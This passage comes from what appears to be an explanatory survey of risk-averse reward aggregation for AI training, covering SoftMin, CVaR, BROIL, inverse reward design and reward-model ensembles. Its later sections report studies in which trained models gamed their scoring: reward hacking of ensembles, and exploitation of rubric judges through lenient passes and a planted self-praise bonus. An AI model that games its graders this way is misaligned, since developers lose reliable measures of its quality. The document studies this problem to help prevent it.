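If equity instead means equal fates, it conflicts more directly with catastrophe aversion. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) gives the example of a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the places, so that exactly two passengers die, or let all four board, with an even chance that everyone lives or everyone drowns. Each passenger has a one-half chance of dying either way. A skipper who wants to avoid a catastrophe would draw lots, while one who wants the passengers to share a fate would let them all board.

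*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, a later paper by Keeney and Winkler, measures the two kinds of equity separately and includes both in one utility function, along with the number of deaths.

People's preferences don't settle the question. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person among N with an independent risk of 1/N for everyone. In a large population, the independent risks give about a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. Most respondents were averse to catastrophe, but later research has on the whole found more evidence against this aversion than for it.

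### Behind the veil of ignorance

Another of Harsanyi's arguments turns inequality between people into risk for one person. That person chooses between societies without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. For them, a society in which one person gets 9 and another gets 3 is a coin flip between 9 and 3. This is a version of the veil of ignorance, and Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, describes it as treating personal identity as risky. Drawing an objective at random turned SoftMin into an entropic risk measure in the same way.

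Harsanyi and John Rawls drew different conclusions from this thought experiment because they disagreed about how to choose under uncertainty. Harsanyi applied expected utility theory, so the society is worth the average, 6. Rawls argued that people behind the veil should choose the society whose worst position is best, so this society is worth only 3, the value of its worst position.

The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between them. In her theory, a person values a gamble by starting from the guaranteed minimum and adding the possible gain, weighted by a function r of its probability. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which makes the society worth 3 + ¼ × 6 = 4.5. Buchak argues that anyone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. CVaR has the same form, with an r that stays at zero until p reaches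 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1.

Suppose now that someone behind the veil has to choose between the coin-example policies, and will receive one of the two scores at random.

| Policy | Possible scores | Average | Minimum | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 10 or 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 10 or 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Steady | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Alternating and All-or-nothing each give an even chance of 10 or 0, so they tie under every rule, and under any other attitude to risk that depends only on the chances of one's own final score. The veil can therefore justify caution in general, but not a preference for one kind of spread over the other. It also suits scores belonging to different people better than scores for accuracy and safety, because a patient receives both of those at once.

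### What a single reward can express

A designer with a clear and consistent preference may still be unable to write it down as a reward. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such rewards can't express most preferences over several objectives or the standard forms of risk aversion.

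#### Several objectives

Let J₁ to J_k be a policy's average returns on k objectives, with rewards R₁ to R_k. Suppose a designer ranks policies using these averages, and some single reward puts every policy in the same order. Skalse and Abate's theorem states that the reward

w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k

then gives that order too, for some fixed weights. A single reward therefore can't reproduce a ranking by the lowest average, by strict priority or by the number of thresholds met, except in trivial cases such as when one objective always has the lowest average.

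Take an agent that repeatedly chooses between an action worth 1 point for accuracy and another worth 1 point for safety. If it picks the accurate action with probability p, its average scores per step are p and 1 − p. The lower of these is highest at p = ½. A single reward that pays r₁ for one action and r₂ for the other averages

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂

This is a straight line in p, so it can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Diamond's preference for tossing a coin conflicts with expected utility for the same reason. Skalse and Abate call their result analogous to Harsanyi's theorem, but it needs a separate proof because there can be infinitely many histories, and an agent's policies can produce only some of the probability distributions over them.

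The theorem keeps the environment and the discount factor fixed, and it requires the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Matching only the top of the ranking is much easier. If a policy never randomises and depends only on the current state, a designer can make it the best one by giving a reward of 0 for the action it would take and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. The easier method also requires the designer to know the best policy beforehand.

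#### Risk aversion

The other theorem concerns histories, meaning endless sequences of states and actions. Suppose two rewards put all possible histories in the same order, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. Then their total discounted returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy

G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b above zero. A designer can therefore change the scale and the zero point of the return but can't bend it. This rules out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions of the return.

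Suppose an agent can earn 0 or 4 points at each of two steps, without discounting, and the designer wants to maximise the expected square root of the total. The square roots of 0, 4 and 8 are 0, 2 and about 2.83, so the first 4 points should add 2 and the next 4 only about 0.83. But if the state and action are the same at both steps, the reward has to be the same too.

The proof requires γ to be at least 0.5 so that a sequence made up of two repeated steps can produce any mixture of their rewards, much as a string of binary digits can represent any fraction. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem also holds for smaller values, but γ is usually at least 0.9 in practice.

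The theorem also covers histories that could never happen in a particular environment. If each state can be reached in only one way, as in a tree, and the reward stops at the end of each branch, the designer can transform the return in any way. Skalse and Abate set this exception aside because designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward wouldn't work in another one.

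However, the exception usually applies to a language model that writes single answers. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, so it records everything the model has written, and the reward model scores only the finished answer. A developer therefore needs only the reward model's scores to apply SoftMin or an exponential. The theorem is an obstacle for agents that collect rewards throughout a long task. The result about several objectives still applies to single answers when a rule depends on averages over many answers. MaxMin-RLHF uses such a rule, and it switches between reward models during training instead of relying on one fixed reward.

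#### Adding memory

Adding the running total of reward to the state, the usual remedy for CVaR, also gets around the limit on risk aversion. The reward for a step can then be the increase in utility,

f(new total) − f(old total)

In the square-root example, the agent gets a reward of 2 for the first 4 points and 0.83 for the next 4. These rewards add up to the utility of the final total. With discounting, the designer must also keep track of time and adjust for it. Reward machines, which Skalse and Abate cite, add memory by attaching a small automaton to the reward function.

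If the agent keeps a running total for each objective, a single reward can express any ESR rule, such as the expected minimum. It still can't express the minimum of the averages, because under that rule the value of one episode depends on what happens in others. Skalse and Abate partly explain their result about several objectives by noting that the best choice may depend on what the agent has already collected. That is true if every episode has to be balanced, but if only the averages matter, an agent without memory can do equally well by randomising, as at p = ½ above. For rules based on averages, they suggest adjusting the policy directly to raise a smooth function of J₁ to J_k, instead of using a single reward.

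## What if the scores are competing estimates of one true goal?

Weighted sums, minimums and thresholds all assume that each score measures something the designer cares about. But the scores may instead be several estimates of one thing. For example, a developer might train five reward models on the same human preferences and get five different scores for one answer. The developer wants a good answer, not high scores for their own sake, and doesn't know which model is right.

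If the scores are competing estimates of one goal, drawing one at random from a row represents the developer's real uncertainty about which estimate is right. When the scores measure separate objectives, such as the accuracy and safety of an answer, the draw is only a mathematical device, because a patient receives both. Penalising the spread between competing estimates is ordinary risk aversion, with probabilities that evidence can change, and SoftMin, the smooth minimum in RVPO, becomes an entropic risk measure in the full sense. Uncertainty about the goal is a third source of spread, alongside uneven objectives and varying outcomes. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and call chance in the world aleatoric.

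### A disputed action

Suppose an office assistant has to free up disk space. It can delete an old project folder, or it can delete only temporary files.

| Option | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the project folder | 10 | 2 |
| Delete temporary files | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the first score measures space freed, the second measures how easily the owner can find old work, and the owner values a point of each equally. Deleting the folder scores 6 on average, and deleting temporary files scores 5. By deleting the folder, the owner gives up some convenience for a larger gain in space, which is a fair trade. The result is certain, so there is no risk to avoid.

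Suppose both scores are estimates of how much the owner will value the result overall. One estimate treats the folder as clutter, and the other treats it as records the owner still needs. If the two are equally likely to be right, deleting the folder has an even chance of being worth 10 or 2. The CVaR of deleting it at α = 0.5 is 2, compared with 5 for the temporary files, so a cautious assistant leaves the folder alone.

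The assistant could also ask the owner whether the folder is clutter. If asking lowers the score by one point, the result is worth 9 when the folder is clutter and 4 when it isn't, since in that second case the assistant deletes only temporary files. The average is 6.5, so even a risk-neutral assistant gains by asking. If the scores were for space and convenience, asking would only lose a point, since the owner's reply couldn't change either score.

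### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the probabilities from the reward that a designer wrote down. In its example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover. The written reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and the method treats it as evidence about the true reward.

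The main assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test them. For each possible true reward R,

P(R | proxy) ∝ P(R) × e^(βV(R)) / Z(R)

Here V(R) is the value under R of the proxy's behaviour in the test environment, and β reflects how skilled the designer is. Z(R) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. A reward function becomes more probable if the chosen proxy does well under it compared with the other proxies.

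Because the test environment had no lava, V and Z don't depend on the value that R gives to lava, and the proxy provides no evidence about it. Suppose lava was equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points beforehand. Those probabilities stay the same, and their average is 0. A robot that maximised expected reward would drive across the lava whenever that was the shorter way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expectation over reward functions is the same as planning with their average, so all the work of estimating the uncertainty would go to waste. Their robot instead draws a sample of reward functions and chooses the route with the best worst case:

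max over routes of [ min over sampled R of R(route) ]

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled functions.

In simulated gridworlds, the cautious robot mostly avoided the lava, while a robot that took the proxy literally often drove into it. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching terrain readings during testing but conflicting ones later. The literal robot headed for cells that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both identified. In a harder version, each cell had 50 raw measurements instead of a terrain label. The method still worked well when the proxy used those measurements directly. It worked less well when the proxy relied on a classifier that was trained only on the three safe terrains and sometimes mistook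 lava for the target.

The method treats unfamiliar good things like unfamiliar bad ones. A robot that assumes the worst about lava also assumes the worst about an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

#### Choosing a reference point

Rewards usually have no natural zero, and worst-case planning depends on where one puts it. Suppose there are two possible reward functions. Route A is worth 3 under the first and 6 under the second, and route B is worth 1 and 7. A has the better worst case, 3 against 1. Subtracting B's value from both routes under each function changes no preference under either function, but it gives B the better worst case, because B is now worth 0 under both while A is worth 2 and −1.

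Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in their gridworlds, and the robot's typical behaviour in the test environment worked best. They say this is because the new maps were similar enough for the robot to find a route like its old ones. They don't expect the same choice to suit every problem.

### CVaR over reward functions

Planning for the worst reward function can be far too cautious, since one implausible function can rule out a good action. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use CVaR instead and mix it with the average. If V is a policy's expected return under a reward function drawn from the distribution, their method, BROIL, maximises

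q E[V] + (1 − q) CVaR[V]

where q runs from 0 for full caution to 1 for none. With q = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the office assistant's options come out as follows:

| Option | Folder is clutter | Owner needs folder | Average | CVaR | BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project folder | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Delete temporary files | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask first | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 5.25 |

The mixture favours asking, but CVaR alone favours deleting the temporary files, because asking loses a point and CVaR counts only the worst half of the possibilities, which includes no good news to offset that loss.

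BROIL is also much easier to solve than a problem that limits the variance of outcomes. For each reward function, the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Maximising CVaR over a finite sample of reward functions is therefore a linear programme, which standard methods can solve quickly. Brown and colleagues solved cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the objective to problems with continuous states and actions, where the linear programme can't be used.

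In one test, a factory decides whether to replace the parts of ageing machines. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing probably costs little but has a small chance of costing a lot. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible cost functions and applied CVaR to the worst 1%. The risk-neutral policy never replaced anything. The fully cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate policies had slightly lower expected returns than the risk-neutral one but did much better in the worst cases.

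In the other test, an agent saw one demonstration that kept to white cells and avoided red ones. The demonstration didn't show how bad red was, or what to do in a corner the demonstrator never visited. The test compared two fully cautious policies that differed only in their reference point. The policy that maximised CVaR of the agent's own return took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might carry penalties too and a longer route would cross more of them. The policy that maximised CVaR of the agent's return minus the demonstrator's avoided red altogether.

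#### The same goal for every answer

Suppose the two scores in the coin example are equally likely guesses about one goal. Whichever guess is right, the Alternating and All-or-nothing policies both score 10 on half of their answers and 0 on the rest, so they are equally risky with respect to the true goal.

BROIL averages over outcomes before it applies CVaR to the guesses. Both policies average 5 under each guess, so it ranks them equally, above Steady, which always scores 4. The expected minimum gives Alternating 0, as if the true goal could change with the coin flip to whichever guess made the answer look worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the minimum separately at each step of a route, which similarly treats the true goal as if it could change from step to step. This worked better than taking one minimum for the whole route, for the practical reason that a small sample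 of reward functions is likely to include one that penalises lava heavily, but less likely to include one that is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

BROIL's averaging also has a drawback, because it leaves the agent indifferent to ordinary bad luck. A designer who worries about both a wrong guess and bad luck could treat the guess and the coin flip as one lottery. Alternating and All-or-nothing then each have an even chance of 10 or 0, so their CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, and Steady ranks first with 4. This approach pools every cell of the score table, as does using SoftMin and the entropic measure with equal coefficients.

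### Ensembles of reward models

For a language model, nobody can list the possible reward functions and work out their probabilities. A cheaper substitute is an ensemble, a group of reward models that developers train separately for the same job. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k that such models give to one answer:

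- mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- worst case = min(R₁, …, R_k)
- variance-penalised = mean − c × variance of R₁, …, R_k

The third formula is the same as RVPO-explicit's, with reward models in place of objectives. Suppose five models give a fluent but off-topic answer scores of 9, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and all give a plain, relevant answer 2.5. The off-topic answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. But its lowest score is 1, and its penalised score with c = 0.5 is −1.6, so both cautious rules pick the relevant answer. The worst-case rule protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it.

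These rules apply to each answer separately, even though the true goal never changes. That makes sense if the models' errors vary between answers, because training favors high-scoring answers and so tends to find ones that some model overrates.

Coste and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. They used values of n as high as 12,500.

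With a single reward model, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score began to fall. Under best-of-n, both cautious rules prevented this decline. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The plain mean did not prevent the decline when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

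Disagreement among the ensemble's reward models helps to explain the difference. In noisy PPO runs, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised the mean score, but only by about 20% when training also penalised the variance. Maximising the mean evidently pushed the language model towards answers that some reward models overrated.

#### Errors that all the models share

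Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using real human preferences. They pretrained five versions of a T5 language model, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each with five different seeds to produce 25 reward models. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when they were used to pick the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time.

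An ensemble can therefore be more or less diverse. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose summaries of Reddit posts, then had a larger reward model judge how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Coste and colleagues used the less diverse kind, whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

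Even the diverse ensembles didn't stop models from exploiting errors in the reward to earn high scores (reward hacking), because the reward models all gave high scores to the same habits. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list format, but after training against an ensemble, about 50% were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, so there was less to get wrong.

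A penalty on disagreement can't correct an error that all the models share. If five models all score an answer 8 when its true worth is 2, their scores don't differ, so there is no disagreement to penalize. An ensemble's scores tend to reflect uncertainty about close calls between familiar answers, but to understate it for answers unlike anything in the training data. Strong training moves the language model towards those unfamiliar answers.

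Researchers also disagree about how best to combine the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the rules, though the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum did worse overall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) argues for the minimum, using one shared network with a separate output layer for each reward model. Part of the difficulty is again that the scores have no fixed zero. If one model scores every response to a prompt 100 points higher than the others do, its score will never be the minimum, even if it predicts the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model to keep the sum of its scores for the two responses in a pair close to zero.

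An ensemble whose members share a network needs fewer computing resources, but its members are probably also more likely to make the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small adapters, which change the network slightly for each member, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers alone.

### Adjusting how far the model may move

Instead of lowering the score of a disputed answer, a developer can limit how far training moves the model towards it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, maximise the average of

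R(y) − σ²(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

R(y) is the ensemble's mean score for answer y and σ²(y) is its variance. The answer's probability is π(y) under the new model and π₀(y) under the starting model. The logarithm is the usual drift penalty, but here the penalty for drifting towards an answer is larger when the reward models disagree about it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, if the reward errors are independent and normally distributed, a simplified version is no more likely than an ordinary limit on drift to leave the model worse than it started.

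They trained GPT-2 80 times with each method, using ten reward models, and scored the results with a larger reward model. The trained model was worse than the starting model in 29% of the ordinary runs and 5% of the variance-aware runs. The average scores, 0.31 and 0.34, were statistically indistinguishable. With Mistral-7B, the share of bad runs fell from 36% to 7% under one source of rewards but only from 48% to 41% under another.

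Earlier results suggested that this safety lowers the average score. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) reported averages of 0.22 for the variance-aware runs, 0.34 for the ordinary runs and 0.19 for the starting model. The variance-aware runs therefore lost most of the improvement that ordinary training produced. The two sets of experiments were similar, so it is hard to say how much the method usually lowers the score.

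Shared errors are a particular problem for this design. If all ten reward models give an answer the same score, σ² is zero and so is the drift penalty. The penalty is therefore weakest for answers that the whole ensemble overrates, such as the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

### Counting how often people compared something

Disagreement between networks is an indirect measure of how little can be learned from the data. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, use the number of comparisons instead. They treat each comparison between two recorded behaviours as a vote and describe a behaviour's chance of winning by a Beta distribution, which narrows as votes accumulate. If the distribution starts flat, a behaviour that won 4 comparisons out of 4 has an estimated chance of 0.83 with a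 standard deviation of 0.14, while one that won 80 out of 100 has 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A cautious agent would prefer the second, even though its estimated chance is slightly lower.

The method uses these distributions to train a reward model that outputs a range of rewards, and then trains a policy to maximise CVaR. In a simulated task, a four-legged robot crossed a field with a risky region. It spent an average of 58 steps per episode in that region when trained with ordinary preference learning, and 22 when trained with the new method. Replacing the Beta distribution with a flat one raised the new method's average to 44 steps, and replacing CVaR with the average reward raised it to 53, so both parts seem to matter. The new method's average return was slightly lower than that of ordinary preference learning (−1,896 versus −1,815), but its return in the worst tenth of episodes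 was better (−2,215 versus −3,092).

However, the risky region disturbed the robot's movements at random. Xu and colleagues generated the preferences themselves, from the true rewards and the number of risky steps. Behaviour in the risky region varied more, so each recorded example from it appeared in fewer comparisons, but results there were also less predictable. The experiment therefore doesn't separate uncertainty about the goal from chance. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on safety preferences and reported fewer harmful answers on 280 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

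### When the disagreement is between people

The spread in scores discussed so far comes from imperfect estimates of one goal, but human raters also often disagree with each other. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60–75%, and they flipped labels at random, which in effect treated every dissenting opinion as a mistake.

The usual preference data can't show whether the scores are estimates of one true goal. Suppose 70% of raters choose answer A over answer B. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers A and some people slip, or 70% strongly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. A standard reward model learns the same gap between the two answers' scores in both cases, ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. With enough data, every member of an ensemble will learn that gap, so the members will barely disagree even if people are sharply divided. MaxMin-RLHF addresses this by fitting a separate model to each group.

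Some of the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues make the assumption explicit. They told a language model to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores for the aesthetic value of a text, with a wider range where people would disagree strongly. They then took the midpoint of the range as the true reward. If half the population would give a poem 90 and the other half 10, its "true" value is 50, even though nobody would give it that score.

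Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, argue that people disagree for systematic reasons and that a system should account for this when choosing an answer. Their method generates several candidate answers without retraining the language model, collects ratings from several people, and picks the answer with the highest entropic value. This value is the entropic risk measure applied to the ratings, with β in place of λ. A variant considers all candidates within a small margin of the highest value and picks the one with the least spread.

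Zou and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding disputed answers. The first is that a high average from a divided group may be luck, because the average of n ratings with standard deviation σ is off by roughly σ/√n. The second is that the division itself is undesirable. If half the raters give an answer 9 and half give it 1, σ is 4. The typical error in the average is then 1 point with 16 raters and 0.1 with 1,600, so the first reason matters less as ratings accumulate. But the entropic value at β = 1 stays at about 1.7 however many people rate the answer.

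In the main human test, one group of raters supplied the scores used to choose answers, and another group judged the results. The disagreement column shows the average standard deviation between raters, and the last column shows the average over the worst tenth of prompts.

| Prompts and method | Average rating | Disagreement | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: highest mean score | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
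| All: DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| All: DARC, least-spread variant | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most disputed fifth: highest mean score | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most disputed fifth: DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| Most disputed fifth: DARC, least-spread variant | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The cautious rules also raised the average rating, which is surprising because the baseline chose answers by their mean score. The statistical reason may explain this, since a high mean from a few divided raters is less likely to hold up with new raters. The last column covers prompts with low average ratings, so it doesn't show how the least satisfied people fared.

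When human ratings aren't available, DARC measures how much a reward model's score changes when someone rewords the answer without changing its style. This sensitivity correlates with human disagreement at about 0.65, and 64 of the 100 prompts DARC marked as most disputed were also among the 100 most disputed by people. The measure is good enough for finding prompts that need human attention, but sensitivity to wording is not the same as a conflict of values. DARC can also apply SoftMin across several reward models. In a test with three, the least-spread variant beat the baseline on 296 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36, but the same three models also judged the results.

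Avoiding disputed answers can also make a system bland. Suppose two-thirds of users would rate an answer 9 and the rest would rate it 3, while everyone would rate a vaguer answer 6.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 7, but at β = 1 its entropic value is about 4.1, below the vaguer answer's 6.5, so DARC picks the vaguer one. If the minority would give some other answer a 9, the system could do better by asking users what they want and giving each group the answer it prefers. A system would miss this option if it treated the minority's ratings as noise or only as a risk.

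But some disagreement is error. A third of raters might mark down a correct statement that antibiotics don't cure colds because they believe otherwise, and an aversion to disagreement would then penalize the correct answer. Developers could ask the same people to rate the answer again after seeing the evidence. Low ratings that rise were probably mistakes, while those that stay low more likely reflect what the raters value, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give them.

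## What does strong optimisation do to each penalty?

Scores from human raters, reward models and rubrics all contain errors, and a model trained against those scores for long enough tends to exploit the errors that raise its score. The formulas for SoftMin and CVaR show which of these exploits each penalty stops, but only for objectives that are measured.

### Goodhart's law and its first measurements

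In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The mildest form comes from ordinary noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which works to some extent because height correlates with ability. Suppose a proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with variances V and N. An answer whose proxy score is one point above average is then truly better by

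V / (V + N)

points on average, or half a point if the variances are equal. The proxy promises too much, but raising it still helps. For true quality to fall, something else has to go wrong. The proxy and the goal might come apart at extreme values, for instance, which *Embedded Agency* compares to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating. This is harder to foresee because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

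Gao and colleagues measured the fall. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges, a plan that Coste and colleagues later followed for ensembles. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The gold score rose, peaked and declined while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

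best-of-n: d(a − b d)  and  reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

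Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

The pattern has since reappeared in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

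### Models that exploit rubric judges

In 2026 several groups found the same rise and fall with rubrics, which might seem harder to exploit than a single learned score because they break quality into explicit criteria.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while GPT-4o mini's rose. GPT-4o mini also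 judged RVPO's medical experiments, so exploitation of the judge may explain part of the late decline there.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one set of models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and another with a stronger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. To find undeserved passes, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met at regular intervals and asked three frontier models to check them. With GPT-4o mini, the share of new passes that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

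The judges often passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. They also gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each kind.

In real training, nobody knows the true score or when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a flaw in the scoring themselves. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started earlier when the feature already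 tended to occur in good answers, presumably because training was reinforcing the two together. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Inflating one score or all of them

Would a soft minimum have helped? Suppose an answer scores 0 on each of three objectives, and a flaw in one judge lets the model raise one score to s without changing the others. At k = 1,

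SoftMin = −ln[(2 + e^(−s)) / 3]

As s grows, e^(−s) vanishes and SoftMin approaches −ln(2/3), about 0.41, while the mean, s/3, grows without limit. An inflated score of 30 adds 10 points to the mean and 0.41 to SoftMin. If the trick also lowers the other two scores by 1, the mean still rises by more than 9 points, but SoftMin falls by about 0.59, so training on SoftMin would discourage the trick.

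More generally, if the model inflates m of M equal scores without limit, SoftMin rises by at most

(1/k) ln[M / (M − m)]

At k = 1, inflating two scores out of three adds at most 1.10, and inflating 16 out of 17 adds at most 2.83. A single judge that the model can't fool therefore keeps the gain small.

If the model inflates all M scores by s, every exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor, e^(−ks), so SoftMin rises by exactly s at every k. This can happen when one model judges every criterion, as in RVPO's medical experiments, because an answer that makes the judge lenient could pass many criteria it doesn't meet. The bonus that Wang and colleagues planted was similar, because it applied to the overall score.

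SFELLA's designers suggested that using several objectives might ease Goodhart's law, because no single measure would then be under too much optimisation pressure, but they left testing this to future work. They also said the measures should be somewhat uncorrelated. The algebra supports this condition, since errors that rise together count as one error, however many criteria the rubric lists.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the protection for the same reason. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with their own remedy, which leaves out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step so that no criterion is a fixed target. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. They therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.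 Even without dropping criteria in blocks, leaving out about half of them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The scores still declined after their peak, but more slowly.

#### A stronger incentive to fake the weakest score

The limit of 0.41 assumes that the three scores start out equal. If objective j has weight w_j in SoftMin before the exploit, inflating it without limit adds

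−(1/k) ln(1 − w_j)

For an answer that scores (1, 1, −2) on accuracy, completeness and safety, inflating the accuracy score raises SoftMin by at most 0.05 at k = 1, while inflating the safety score can raise it by up to 2.40. Faking one point of safety raises SoftMin by 0.86 and the mean by 0.33, so SoftMin gives the model more incentive than the mean does to fool the judge of its weakest objective.

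This may matter more than the protection against enormous scores, because rubric judges only pass or fail each criterion. RVPO also standardises scores within each group of answers, and in a group of 16 a standardised score can't reach 4, so the mean is bounded in practice too. If every answer in a group uses the same trick or shares the same failure, standardising hides it, and training neither rewards nor discourages it.

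Yang and colleagues compared dropout with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. POW3R did worse than ordinary training. SoftMin shifts weight by a different rule, so the result doesn't directly apply, but it is a reason to doubt that concentrating on fewer criteria makes a rubric harder to exploit.

### Exploits that work only some of the time

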